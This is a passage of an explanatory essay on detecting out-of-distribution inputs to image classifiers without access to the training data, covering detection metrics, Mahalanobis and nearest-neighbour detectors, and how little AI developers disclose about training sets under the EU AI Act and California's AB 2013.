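# Out-of-distribution detection without the training data, and why it matters as training sets go undisclosed

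## What out-of-distribution detection is and what a detector needs to know

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of recognising inputs that differ from a machine-learning model's training data, so that the surrounding system can reject them or hand them to a person. Researchers have used the term since 2017, mostly for image classifiers. Many detectors compare a new input with the training data, or with numbers computed from it. If the developer keeps that data private, outsiders who download or rent the model cannot make the comparison. How much detection is still possible depends on what information a detector needs and how much of it the trained model contains.

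Suppose a classifier has learned from photographs to tell cats, dogs and horses apart, and someone gives it a chest X-ray. It can only answer "cat", "dog" or "horse", and it returns "cat" with a probability of 93%. Nothing in that output distinguishes it from a correct answer about a cat.

The case is invented, but Wollek, Willem and colleagues (2022), in *A knee cannot have lung disease*, tested a similar one in medicine. They gave X-rays of hands, arms and other body parts to CheXnet, a classifier for 14 conditions visible in chest X-rays. Without an added detector, it rejected none of these images and could label a knee as having lung disease. A staff member could cause this error simply by mixing up the labels of a patient's X-rays. A false urgent finding can then push someone with a real emergency down the queue.

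### What counts as out-of-distribution

An in-distribution (ID) input comes from the distribution that produced the training data. In a looser sense, it is an input that the model's user has declared normal. The two senses can differ even for a small model. CheXnet's network learned first from ImageNet, a large collection of web photographs, and then from chest X-rays. Wollek and colleagues still count ImageNet photographs as OOD because the task is chest X-rays. For CLIP, a model that matches images with text, *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection and Beyond in Vision Language Model Era* (Miyai, Yang and colleagues, 2024) defines an image as OOD if it fits none of the class names the user supplies, regardless of the training data.

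Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023) found no formal definition of OOD in earlier work, so they wrote one in *OpenOOD v1.5*, a benchmark suite for comparing detectors. They define OOD relative to a reference distribution over pairs of inputs and labels. A second distribution is OOD if, for any fraction below 100%, some region holds more than that fraction of the second distribution's probability and a vanishingly small amount of the reference's. Roughly, almost all samples from the second distribution fall where samples from the reference are extremely rare. Their example is a picture of a car, compared with a dataset of labelled animals.

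The definition compares whole distributions, but a detector must judge one image at a time, and nobody can write down the probability density of animal photographs. In practice, researchers use classes instead and call an image OOD if its true class is not one of the classifier's classes.

That shortcut covers only one way inputs can change. **Semantic shift** means new classes, such as a bicycle shown to the animal classifier. **Covariate shift** means the same classes with a different appearance, such as a blurred photo or a pencil sketch of a dog. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) treats the two shifts as independent, so an input can show either one or both, as the X-ray does.

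Detection research mostly targets semantic shift, according to *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection*, a 2021 survey by Yang, Zhou and colleagues. Under covariate shift, researchers usually want the classifier to keep working, so Zhang and colleagues count a blurred dog as in-distribution (ID). "Dog" is still the right answer, and a detector that flags the image has made an error. An engineer who wants to know when a camera lens is dirty would count the same flag as a success. The right response also varies, and *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) lists cleaning up the input, discarding it and retraining the model as options.

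Researchers also grade OOD inputs by distance. In the first version of the benchmark suite, *OpenOOD* (2022), near-OOD data differ from ID data only in their classes, while far-OOD data also look obviously different. For a classifier of ten kinds of object in small colour photographs, other objects photographed in the same style are near and handwritten digits are far. This grading doesn't work for ImageNet, whose 1,000 classes are so varied that almost anything resembles one of them. Zhang and colleagues therefore sorted the ImageNet test sets by how poorly detectors performed on them. "Near" in ImageNet tests thus partly means "difficult for the detectors of 2023", and poor scores on near-OOD sets partly result from how the sets were sorted.

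### From an image to an alarm

A classifier turns an image into a label in stages. Most of its layers convert the pixels into a vector of **features**, *z*, which has between 768 and 2,560 entries in the networks tested by Liu, Lochman and Zach (2023), in *GEN*. The final layer multiplies the features by a weight matrix *W* and adds a bias vector *b*. The result is one raw score per class, the **logits**: *f* = *Wz* + *b*. The **softmax** function then converts the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total:

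*p*ᵢ = exp(*f*ᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(*f*ⱼ)

Suppose the classifier gives the X-ray logits of 4.0 for cat, 1.0 for dog and 0.5 for horse. The exponentials are 54.6, 2.7 and 1.6, so cat gets 93% of the total. The probabilities must add up to one across the three animals, with no entry for "none of these". Softmax also discards the overall level of the logits. Logits of 14.0, 11.0 and 10.5 would give the same probabilities, because only the differences between logits matter. A detector with access to the logits can therefore use their overall level, which can't be recovered from the probabilities.

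The detector computes one number from all this, the **score** *S*(*x*), and compares it with a **threshold** τ. If *S*(*x*) ≥ τ, it accepts the input as ID; otherwise it raises an alarm. A higher score here means "more ID", though some authors, including Zhang and colleagues, reverse the scale. The simplest score is the highest softmax probability, which is 0.93 for the X-ray.

As the X-ray shows, confidence is an imperfect guide. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (2018) gives part of the reason, which is geometric. ReLU networks, a very common type, are built from units that pass on positive values and replace negative ones with zero, so the whole network is piecewise linear. Along a straight line leading far from the training data, the logits eventually grow in proportion to distance. The gap between the largest logit and the rest generally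 grows too, so softmax pushes the top probability towards one.

Networks can be overconfident even on inputs that are not very far from their training data. *Robustness of Epinets against Distributional Shifts* (2022) reports that standard networks were more confident on ImageNet-O, a set of photographs from classes outside their training set, than on ordinary ImageNet test images. A detector that relied on confidence to tell the two sets apart would do worse than chance.

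### Measuring a detector

Most papers report two measures. **AUROC** (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a random ID input scores higher than a random OOD input. Guessing gives 50% and perfect separation gives 100%. **FPR95** (the false positive rate at a 95% true positive rate) is the share of OOD inputs that the detector accepts when its threshold accepts 95% of ID inputs, so lower is better.

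Take ten inputs to the animal classifier, scored by their highest softmax probability:

| | Scores |
|---|---|
| Five animal photographs (ID) | 0.98, 0.95, 0.90, 0.84, 0.62 |
| Five other images (OOD) | 0.93 (the X-ray), 0.70, 0.55, 0.41, 0.30 |

There are 5 × 5 = 25 ways to pair an ID input with an OOD input. The photographs at 0.98 and 0.95 score higher than all five OOD images. Those at 0.90 and 0.84 score higher than every OOD image except the X-ray, and the one at 0.62 scores higher than three. The ID input therefore scores higher in 5 + 5 + 4 + 4 + 3 = 21 of the 25 pairs, which gives an AUROC of 84%.

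For FPR95, the threshold has to accept at least 95% of the animals. Accepting four of the five would be only 80%, so it must accept all five, which puts it at 0.62. Two of the five OOD images also score above 0.62 (0.93 and 0.70), so FPR95 is 40%.

If one of the animal photographs scored 0.35 instead of 0.62, AUROC would fall from 84% to 76%. FPR95 would double to 80%, because the threshold would have to drop to 0.35, letting four of the five OOD images through. FPR95 depends heavily on the least typical ID inputs, while AUROC averages over all inputs, so the two metrics can rank detectors differently. Liu and colleagues compared their own score with the older energy score on ImageNet-O, using a network called Swin. Their score had the better AUROC (84.5% against 82.0%) but the worse FPR95 (54.0% against 45.9%).

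The definition of FPR95 varies. Zhang and colleagues treat OOD inputs as the "positive" class, so their FPR95 is the share of ID inputs wrongly flagged when the detector catches 95% of OOD inputs. On the toy list, the same ten scores give 60% under their definition instead of 40%.

Neither measure accounts for how common OOD inputs are. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) describes the stream of inputs as a mixture with an unknown OOD share. That share strongly affects what fraction of alarms are real. Suppose 100 inputs in 10,000 are OOD and the detector has an FPR95 of 40%. It catches 60 of the OOD inputs but also rejects 5% of the 9,900 normal ones, which is 495 false alarms, so about one alarm in nine is real.

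### The usual test sets

Most large-scale comparisons use ImageNet-1k as the ID data. It has 1,000 classes and about 1.2 million training images. The OOD images come from other public collections. The table gives results for the simplest score, the highest softmax probability, on a standard network, ResNet-50. Wang, Lu and colleagues (2025) measured these results in *Frustratingly Easy Feature Reconstruction for Out-of-Distribution Detection*.

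| OOD test set | Contents | AUROC | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist | Photographs of living species | 93.8% | 29.7% |
| Textures | Surfaces and patterns | 84.9% | 50.0% |
| SUN | Scenes, indoors and outdoors | 84.6% | 59.6% |
| Places | Scenes, indoors and outdoors | 84.3% | 61.0% |
| ImageNet-O | Classes outside ImageNet-1k, in images that mislead classifiers | 62.3% | 89.6% |
| OpenImage-O | Varied photographs selected from the Open Images collection | not tested | not tested |

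Results vary so much across test sets that their average depends largely on which sets are included. Miyai and colleagues consider the common ImageNet benchmark easy, because most of its OOD images have little to do with ImageNet's classes. The same simple score reached an average AUROC of 76% on the two sets that Zhang and colleagues call near-OOD (SSB-hard and NINCO) and 85% on their far-OOD sets.

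The benchmark's training set, ImageNet-1k, is also public, which matters more for the problem of private training data. Anyone who tests a detector on the benchmark can compute whatever they like from the training set, so leaving it out is the researcher's choice. Results from this setting can show how much a detector loses without the training data, but the researcher still has the ID images for everything else, including tuning and evaluation.

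### Post-hoc, training-free and data-free

A **post-hoc** detector can be added to a finished model without retraining it, but it may still need data, which the term makes easy to overlook. Gupta, Balia and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Continual Learning*, split post-hoc detectors into those that work only at inference time, when the model is processing inputs, and those that first compute statistics from ID data in a calibration step. They count eight of the 14 post-hoc detectors in their benchmark as "data-agnostic" and six as "data-dependent".

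Some papers don't separate post-hoc methods that need the training data from those that don't. Zhao, Cao and colleagues (2023), for example, in *Distilling the Unknown to Unveil Certainty*, describe post-hoc methods in general as needing no access to the training data, but the six that Gupta and colleagues call data-dependent do need it.

"Training-free" usually means the same as post-hoc. Gul, Elmahallawy and colleagues (2026), in *Prototype Fusion*, call their detector training-free, and it changes no weights. But it scores an input by its similarity to the average features of each class, and computing those averages takes a labelled set of ID images, which they draw from the training data. Barkley and Culbertson (2026), in *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning*, still fit their detectors to a sample of data, though they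 need no labels and don't change the model's weights. Krumpl and colleagues use "sample-free" for detectors that need no OOD examples, but several of the 21 detectors they test compute statistics from the ImageNet training images.

These terms are accurate, but a user without the training set needs a narrower one. A **data-free** detector is a post-hoc detector whose score uses only the input and the released model. Its opposite is a **statistics-based** detector, whose score uses **training-set statistics**, such as class means, covariances or stored features, that someone obtained by running the training set through the finished model.

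### What the user may hold

Between having the whole training set and having nothing lie several intermediate positions. The table runs from most access to least.

| The user has | What a detector can work with | Example of a score |
|---|---|---|
| The full training set | Any statistic, down to the features of every training image | Distance to the nearest training images in feature space |
| Statistics shipped by the developer | Whatever the developer chose to compute and release | Distance to the class means |
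| A small ID sample | Rougher estimates of the same statistics | Similarity to class averages, as in Gul and colleagues |
| The weights only | Features, logits and gradients for any input, and the weights themselves | Fit between the features and the final layer's weights, as in Wang and colleagues |
| Output probabilities only | One probability per class | A measure of how spread out the probabilities are, as in Liu and colleagues |
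| The answer only | One label per query | None from a single query |

Liu and colleagues designed their score for users who get only output probabilities, on the grounds that commercial models are often black boxes with confidential training data. A user who gets only the predicted label can at best send in many altered copies of an input and check whether the label changes, or screen inputs with a separate model first.

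The ordering is less tidy than it looks in a table because it mixes access to data with access to the model. A hospital that rents a diagnostic service may have thousands of suitable scans of its own but no access to the model's weights. Someone who downloads an **open-weight model**, one whose parameters are public, may have the weights but no suitable data.

A model's weights file can also contain statistics about its training set. Many image networks have batch-normalisation layers, which rescale activations using averages and variances recorded during training and stored in that file. Gul and colleagues mention an existing detector that uses these statistics. It still counts as data-free because the statistics are part of the released model.

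### Three places where data enters

A detector may need the training data for its formula, its settings or its threshold, and may need it for one but not the others.

The most obvious use of training data is in a detector's **formula**. A detector based on Mahalanobis distance, for instance, measures how far an input's features lie from each class mean, adjusted for how the features vary together, so it can't be computed without the class means and the covariance matrix. The highest softmax probability needs only the model's output. Using training statistics can improve detection a lot, although the ranking of detectors varies widely between tests. In the chest X-ray study, the Mahalanobis detector reached an average AUROC of 98%, while two detectors that used only the model's outputs reached 72% and 73%. In Wang and colleagues' ImageNet comparison on ResNet-50, a Mahalanobis detector averaged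 62%, below the 82% of the highest softmax probability.

**Settings** are the adjustable constants in a formula, and their dependence on data is easier to miss. The score of Liu and colleagues uses no training data, but somebody has to choose its exponent and its cut-off on the number of classes. Zhang and colleagues point out that earlier researchers often chose such values using the same test images they reported results for. Their own benchmark follows much better practice by setting aside separate validation images, which for ImageNet-1k means 5,000 ID images and 1,763 OOD images. Even so, the published result of a detector with a data-free formula can depend partly on several thousand images sorted into ID and OOD, which a user would not have if the model's training data were private.

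Borrowing a detector's settings from another model is risky. Krumpl and colleagues tested 56 networks that had the same architecture and training set and differed only in training recipe, and found that many detectors' performance changed substantially from one network to the next.

Some detectors, such as ReAct, need training data only to choose a setting. ReAct caps unusually large feature values before computing a score, and the cap is the only number it needs from the training data. Liu and colleagues therefore list it as dependent on training data, while Gupta and colleagues classify it mainly as an inference-time method.

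Practically every detector needs ID data to set its **threshold**. Wang and colleagues note that the usual practice is to choose a threshold that a high proportion of ID data, such as 95%, passes. AUROC doesn't reflect this need because it averages over all possible thresholds. FPR95 does use a specific threshold, but the evaluator sets it using ID test images, so the metric assumes that ID data is available. A paper can therefore report excellent results for a data-free score without giving readers a way to decide when to flag an input.

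The threshold of 0.62 was easy to find in the toy list because the table marked which five scores belonged to animals. Without the marks, the list is 0.98, 0.95, 0.93, 0.90, 0.84, 0.70, 0.62, 0.55, 0.41, 0.30. A cut at 0.75 rejects one of the animals and accepts the X-ray. A cut at 0.5 accepts every animal but also three of the five OOD images. We can't tell from the scores alone which cut is better.

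## How much developers disclose about training data, and the argument that follows

A researcher who tests detectors on ImageNet can go back to the training images at any time. Someone who downloads a commercial model often can't, and that difference underlies an argument for data-free detection. The argument has four premises:

1. Many users run models whose training data they cannot see.
2. Strong detectors need statistics from that data.
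3. Substitutes, such as a user's own collection of normal inputs, do not fully replace it.
4. Data-free detectors work well enough to use.

If all four hold, data-free detection gains value as disclosure shrinks.

When a training set goes private, a data-free detector improves only relative to the alternatives. It gives an image the same score either way, so its accuracy stays the same. Suppose that on some task a statistics-based detector has an AUROC of 92%, a data-free detector 86% and a detector built on a substitute dataset 80% (the figures are invented). While the training set is public, the data-free detector's only possible advantage is convenience. Once the set is private, the statistics-based detector is unavailable and the data-free detector is the best option by six points. Premise 2 matters because if the first two figures were equal, the user could switch to the data-free detector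 without losing accuracy.

Premise 3 is too weak to support the argument. If the substitute's AUROC rose from 80% to 89%, it still wouldn't fully replace the training data, but it would beat the data-free detector, so a user who could assemble it should do so. The argument needs the stronger claim that substitutes usually perform worse than data-free detectors or cost too much to collect.

Premises 2 to 4 concern the performance of detectors, and later sections test them. Premise 1 concerns what developers publish.

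### The Transparency Index

The broadest evidence on premise 1 covers foundation models, large models trained on varied data and used for many purposes. Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, scored 13 companies on 100 indicators of openness. The mean score was 40.69 out of 100, compared with 58 the year before. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each. Training data was among the areas companies disclosed least about, along with computing power, usage and the models' effects on the economy.

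Part of the fall from 58 comes from a change in measurement rather than a decline in openness. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the project's website, the researchers changed the indicators for the first time and made several of them stricter. They don't estimate how many points of the fall are due to these changes.

The list of companies changed too. The four new ones, DeepSeek (32), Alibaba (26), xAI and Midjourney, all scored below the mean, while the other nine averaged about 49. The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report also fell, from 74% to 30%.

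Some of the decline is real. Meta's score fell 29 points and Mistral's fell 37, and Wan and colleagues found cases where a company no longer disclosed something it had published before. But the mean score in 2023 was 37, slightly lower than in 2025. The index is much better evidence that disclosure is low than that it is steadily shrinking. Premise 1 requires only that disclosure is low, because data-free detection can be valuable wherever training data is private, whether or not secrecy is growing.

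Even a high score wouldn't necessarily help a detector's user. Twenty of the 100 indicators concern data, and developers can satisfy most of them with descriptions, such as the five largest public datasets, the name of the web crawler or the mix of languages. Only two come close to what a statistics-based detector needs. One is whether any third party has direct access to the data, and the other is whether the developer describes the data in enough detail for outsiders to replicate it. A company could earn the other 18 points without giving outsiders enough information to compute class means.

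The index covers companies known mainly for language models and image generators, whereas researchers usually test detectors on image classifiers trained on ImageNet. It has no figures for models such as an X-ray classifier that a hospital buys from a small supplier, so there is much less evidence that premise 1 holds for them.

### Open weights without open data

People often call a model "open" if they can download its weights, even if the developer hasn't released its training data. The five open-weight developers in the index average roughly 50 points, compared with roughly 35 for the closed ones, but that lead depends entirely on IBM and AI21 Labs. Those two average 81, while DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba average 30.

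In 2021, OpenAI released the weights of CLIP, a model that matches images with text, but kept its 400 million training pairs of images and text private. Researchers who build out-of-distribution detectors on the original CLIP are therefore already working without the training set.

The four-premise argument best fits models with open weights and undisclosed training data. Withholding the data makes data-free detection more valuable, and many data-free detectors require only the weights. Many of these detectors can't be used on a closed model, which leaves those that work from outputs, such as the GEN score of Liu and colleagues.

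Some developers release both a model's weights and its training data. The Swiss AI Initiative, for example, published the weights of its Apertus language model along with the means to reconstruct its training data. Premise 1 is false for users of such models. They also wouldn't need to process the whole training set, because a random sample of a few thousand inputs gives a good estimate of an average.

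### The European duty to publish a summary

Since 2 August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has required providers of general-purpose AI models to publish a summary of their training content. For models already on the market by that date, providers have until August 2027. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) describes the official template, a six-page form covering the provider and the model, the sources of data (public datasets, private datasets, crawled websites, user data and synthetic data), and how the provider processed the data. The summary's stated purpose is to help people such as copyright holders enforce their rights. Under the Act, the summary should prioritise broad coverage over technical detail.

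Providers were slow to comply. By 12 January 2026, an exhaustive search by Blankvoort and colleagues had found five summaries, none from a major provider. The EU's AI Office couldn't yet penalise anyone.

The EU's enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, as Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. Five days later, the AI Accountability Lab, a research group at Trinity College Dublin, had found 39 public summaries of training data and judged that another 20 were missing (*Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing*, 2026). By early December, the group's running tracker, *GPAI Training Transparency*, listed 80 summaries and 46 models that appeared to lack one.

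The number of summaries has risen sixteenfold since January, but the share of models that have one has stayed at about two thirds since August, if the lab's preliminary lists of missing summaries are right. Surprisingly, those lists include several Granite models from IBM, which earned the highest score in the Transparency Index's history, and OpenAI's GPT-OSS, whose weights anyone can download.

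The quality of the summaries matters more for detection than their number. The AI Accountability Lab grades each one for transparency and usefulness. The best summary from Pleias, a small French developer, got an A+ for both. OpenAI's summary for GPT-6 Astra got a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness, and the one for DeepSeek-V4 got a D+ for both. These grades measure how well a summary serves people such as copyright holders, so even an A+ doesn't mean a detector could use the summary.

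In its August review, the AI Accountability Lab found that no provider had named the specific websites it crawled, although the template calls for them. Most providers said they had used Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, without giving the version. The archive's operators add new collections periodically, so an outsider who knew the version could find out which pages the developer could have used, but not which ones it kept after filtering.

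Enforcement may improve disclosure. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to providers on 24 August, as Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The AI Accountability Lab, citing press reports, says the office is investigating compliance with the duty to publish a summary of training data in particular.

### California's law and xAI's appeal

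California has a similar rule, AB 2013. Since 1 January 2026, section 3111 of the California Civil Code has required developers of generative AI to post a "high-level summary" of their training datasets. The law covers systems released since the start of 2022 and lists 12 topics for the summary, including the data's sources or owners, the collection period and whether the data contains personal information. Developers can give the number of data points "in general ranges". For labelled data, they must state the types of labels but needn't say which example has which label.

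The disclosures so far are broad. According to *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026), OpenAI's disclosure lists public material, data from partnerships, information from users and human trainers, and synthetic data, and says collection began around 2018. xAI's disclosure also names only broad groups.

xAI objected even to this level of disclosure and sued California's attorney general at the end of December 2025. It argued that datasets are trade secrets, "valuable precisely because they are not public", as Bloomberg Law reported in *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). In early March 2026, a federal judge refused to block the law while the case proceeds, writing that the company's reliance on "generalizations and hypotheticals" made it hard to find that it was likely to win (Bloomberg Law, *X.AI Fails to Block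 California AI Training-Transparency Law*, 2026).

xAI appealed, and the Ninth Circuit heard the argument on 18 November 2026. It had published no decision by 28 November, Popular AI reports, and the duty to disclose remains in force. The appeal concerns only the refusal to block the law temporarily, so a ruling will not settle whether it is constitutional.

The outcome of the case matters little for out-of-distribution detection because the training set will stay private either way. California's lawyers defend the law partly by arguing that it requires only high-level descriptions and that xAI hasn't identified any trade secret it would have to reveal. If the state wins on that argument, it will be because the summaries are too general to expose the data.

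### Why a summary can't produce a class mean

Better compliance would not solve the problem, because a statistics-based detector needs a different kind of information. Write φ(*x*) for the features that the network computes from an input *x*. The mean for class *c*, which has *n*₍c₎ training examples, is

*μ*₍c₎ = (1/*n*₍c₎) Σ φ(*x*ᵢ), summed over every training example *x*ᵢ with label *c*.

Computing it requires the training examples, their labels, and the trained network. An open-weight release includes the network, but a summary of the training data only describes the examples and labels.

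Even if the developer of the classifier of cats, dogs and horses published a flawless summary of its training data, many different training sets would fit the description. The summary might describe 10,000 to 100,000 photographs from public websites, collected from 2018 to 2021, each labelled with one of the three animals. The cat photographs could be mostly studio portraits or mostly outdoor snapshots.

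To keep the arithmetic small, let the network have only two features and let each set contain two cats:

| | Features of the two cats | Class mean |
|---|---|---|
| Studio portraits | (4, 1) and (6, 1) | (5, 1) |
| Outdoor snapshots | (1, 3) and (3, 5) | (2, 4) |

A new image arrives with features (2, 4). If the developer used the outdoor set, the image lies exactly on the cat mean and looks perfectly normal. If the developer used the studio set, it lies 4.2 units away, more than four times as far as either training cat, and a sensible detector would flag it. The summary is the same in both cases. (In reality the two sets would also produce different networks, which makes guessing even harder.)

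The covariance matrix is even harder to obtain. It records how each pair of features varies together around the class means, so it depends on the spread of the examples as well as their average. In the studio set, the second feature doesn't vary at all, while in the outdoor set the two features rise together. A Mahalanobis detector would score the same deviation very differently in the two cases, and you couldn't tell which case applied from a count of images or a list of sources.

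A summary can still help if it names a public dataset, because a user can download that dataset and compute statistics from it. How well the dataset substitutes for the full training set depends on how much of the training data it represents.

### Why the data stays private

Designers of data-free detectors give several reasons for working without the training set. Liu and colleagues cite commercial confidentiality, and Wang and colleagues mention privacy. A hospital, for example, may be allowed to share a classifier but not the patient scans used to train it.

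Sometimes even the developer no longer has the training data. In continual learning, which Gupta and colleagues study, a model learns tasks one after another, often without storing the examples from earlier ones. A detector added later may therefore have to be built without running those examples through the finished network.

Legislation could in principle remove some of these obstacles but not others. A legislature could override commercial secrecy, as California has begun to do in a very limited way. It is unlikely to order the publication of medical records, and data that no longer exists can't be published.

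### Could developers ship the statistics instead?

One objection is that a detector based on class means needs the training images only to compute those means and the covariance matrix. The developer could do this once and release the results with the weights. Users would then get statistics-based detection, and the data would stay private.

The files would be small. ResNet-50, for example, has 2,048 features and 1,000 classes, so the class means come to about two million numbers. A covariance matrix shared by all classes adds another two million. Together they take up around 16 megabytes, about a sixth of the size of the weights. A detector that compares an input with every training image needs more storage, about 10 gigabytes for the features of 1.2 million images.

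Developers already release some training-set statistics when they publish a model with batch-normalisation layers, which store averages and variances. These cover all classes together, so they can't replace class means. Many newer models don't have them, including most language models and vision transformers, which use layer normalisation or a close variant. These methods rescale each input using that input's own values and store no training-set statistics.

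Developers seem to rarely release class means or covariance matrices deliberately. They have little reason to, since neither the European template nor the California law requires feature statistics, and releasing them earns no credit under any of the Transparency Index's 100 indicators.

Privacy is a more serious obstacle than file size, and the risk depends on which statistic the developer releases. Stored features are the riskiest, because anyone with the weights can compute the features of a suspected training image and look for an exact match in the file. If the model was trained on scans of cancer patients, a match reveals that a particular person's scan was in that collection.

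An average over a large class hides individuals much better, but publishing two averages may still expose one of them. Suppose a class has four scans with mean features (5, 3). One patient withdraws consent, so the developer removes that scan and publishes a new mean for the same network, (4, 3). The four scans summed to (20, 12) and the remaining three sum to (12, 9). Subtracting gives (8, 3), the exact features of the withdrawn scan, so the patient's request for deletion has exposed them. The same calculation works for a class of 10,000 if the published means are precise enough.

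Covariance matrices can also leak information about the training set, though less obviously. ImageNet has at most 1,300 training images per class, fewer than the 2,048 features of ResNet-50, so the images in one class can vary around their mean in at most 1,299 independent directions. A covariance matrix computed for that class alone reveals these directions. A training image from the class deviates from the mean only within them, whereas almost any other image also deviates in other directions. Someone with the matrix and the weights could therefore test whether an image was in the training set. The usual Mahalanobis detector pools all 1,000 classes into one matrix, which prevents this particular test because 1.2 million images vary in practically every direction.

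A developer could manage these risks by releasing only pooled covariances and the means of large classes, adding random noise, and not publishing exact updates after deletions. Alternatively, it could keep the statistics private and run the detector itself, returning only a score for each input. But if that score is the distance to the nearest training image, a score of zero reveals that the input is in the training set.

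Statistics shipped with a model also go out of date. Many people download an open-weight model to fine-tune it, which means training it further on their own data. Fine-tuning changes the features, so the developer's class means no longer describe the network the user is running. Recomputing them would require the original training set. For a language model, the developer would first have to decide what the classes are, because there is no short list like "cat, dog, horse" to average over.

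Even so, the objection weakens the four-premise argument. For a classifier that people use as released, a cooperative developer could remove most of the disadvantage of private data by publishing a 16-megabyte file of statistics. The file would probably reveal less about the data's origins than the list of sources that xAI is fighting in court to avoid publishing. Users of models already released can't count on that cooperation, and for them premise 1 holds whenever the developer has released neither the data nor the statistics.

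## Detectors that use training-set statistics

Four well-known detectors use training-set statistics in different ways. One stores the features of every training image, while another needs a single number. The class means and covariance matrix of an image classifier's features fit in a small file. Whether outsiders should care that they lack this file depends on how much it improves detection.

### Mahalanobis distance

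*A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (Lee et al., 2018) introduced the Mahalanobis detector for neural networks. The detector treats the features of each class as a Gaussian, a bell curve in many dimensions, with a separate centre for each class and one shape shared by all classes.

Fitting it takes a labelled training set and one pass through the network. After computing the class means *μ*₍c₎, the developer subtracts from each image's features *z*ᵢ the mean *m*ᵢ of that image's own class, and averages the products of these deviations over all *N* images:

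*V* = (1/*N*) Σ (*z*ᵢ − *m*ᵢ)(*z*ᵢ − *m*ᵢ)ᵀ

This is the shared covariance matrix. The score of a new input with features *z* is minus the squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class:

*S*(*x*) = −min₍c₎ (*z* − *μ*₍c₎)ᵀ *V*⁻¹ (*z* − *μ*₍c₎)

The inverse matrix *V*⁻¹ divides each deviation by the variance in its direction, so a large deviation counts for little in directions where the class varies a lot.

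Take one class with mean (0, 0) and two features that vary independently, with variances of 4 and 0.25. Two inputs arrive, with features (3, 0) and (0, 3). Both lie 3 units from the mean in ordinary (Euclidean) distance, but their squared Mahalanobis distances are

3²/4 = 2.25 and 3²/0.25 = 36.

The input (3, 0) is 1.5 standard deviations from the class mean, and (0, 3) is six. In a two-dimensional Gaussian, the share of examples beyond a squared distance *q* is exp(−*q*/2). So about a third of the class's members lie further out than (3, 0), but only about one in 66 million lies further out than (0, 3).

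An outsider lacks this information about shape. Suppose they know the mean but not the variances, so the best they can do is draw a circle around the mean. To cover 95% of the class, the circle needs a radius of about 4, because the class is stretched in the first direction. The circle therefore accepts both (3, 0) and (0, 3). The Mahalanobis ellipse that covers the same 95% reaches 4.9 units in the first direction and only 1.2 in the second, so it accepts (3, 0) and rejects (0, 3). In ResNet-50 the ellipse has 2,048 axes, and the outsider would have to guess the direction and length of each.

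Lee and colleagues point out that if each class's features were Gaussian, with one covariance shared by all classes, the correct class probabilities would take exactly the form of a softmax. The Gaussian assumption is therefore compatible with a softmax classifier, but this doesn't prove it. They also found that assigning each image to the nearest class mean, by Mahalanobis distance, was about as accurate as the network's own softmax. This is good evidence that the statistics capture what separates the classes, but weaker evidence that they describe the edges of each class's distribution, where the detector has to make its decisions.

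The gains in their tests were large, but not all of them came from the training set. On a network trained on CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes), with photographs of house numbers as the OOD data, the highest softmax probability had an FPR95 of 67.5%. Mahalanobis distance on the final features cut that to 45.5%. Changing the input slightly to raise its score and combining scores from several layers of the network cut it further, to 3.6%. Lee and colleagues tuned these two additions on 1,000 ID images and 1,000 images from the same OOD source as the test. When they tuned with artificially perturbed ID images in place of the OOD ones, FPR95 was 24.2%.

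### k-nearest neighbours

A single mean and a shared shape can describe a class badly. Suppose half of the dog photographs are close-ups with features near (1, 5), and the other half show dogs in landscapes, with features near (5, 1). The class mean is then (3, 3). No dog photograph has features near that point, but an input exactly there gets the best possible Mahalanobis score.

*Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors* (Sun, Ming and colleagues, 2022) avoids this by storing the training features themselves. The method divides each feature vector by its length, leaving only its direction, and keeps the results in a bank. It normalizes a new input's feature vector in the same way, then measures its Euclidean distance to every vector in the bank. The score is minus the *k*-th smallest distance. In the example, the input at (3, 3) ends up 0.58 units from either group of dogs,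 while dogs within a group are almost no distance apart, so the detector can flag it.

The method uses no labels and makes no assumption about the shape of a class, but it depends heavily on dividing each feature vector by its length. ID images tended to have longer feature vectors than OOD images, so two ID images could lie far apart simply because both vectors were long. Without the division, FPR95 on ImageNet was 61 percentage points higher.

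Its results support premise 2 less strongly than the average alone would. On an ordinary ResNet-50, the nearest-neighbour detector had an average FPR95 of 54.7%, compared with 58.4% for the energy score, a data-free score computed from the logits. That lead comes entirely from Textures, where the nearest-neighbour detector accepted 11% of the OOD images and the energy score accepted 54%. On the other three test sets, the nearest-neighbour detector did worse than the energy score by between 4 and 13 points, despite using a bank of 1.2 million training features.

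Sun, Ming and colleagues got a much better average, 38.5%, from a network trained with a contrastive loss, which pulls images of the same class together in feature space. But someone who downloads a finished model can't choose how the developer trained it.

A bank of reference data also requires ongoing storage and maintenance. In *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection*, Yahiaoui, Daniel and colleagues (2026) note that a bank never reduces to a summary of fixed size, and that changing the reference data usually means maintaining a search index. As a compromise, their detector splits each class into clusters and stores only the lowest and highest value of each monitored quantity in each cluster. An input's score depends on how many of these ranges it falls outside.

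### ViM

Logits omit much of the information in the features. The final layer of ResNet-50 maps 2,048 features to 1,000 logits, so the features can change in at least 1,048 independent directions without affecting any logit. An image can be highly unusual in those directions and still produce the same logits as an ordinary photo of a cat, so a detector that uses only the outputs cannot distinguish the two.

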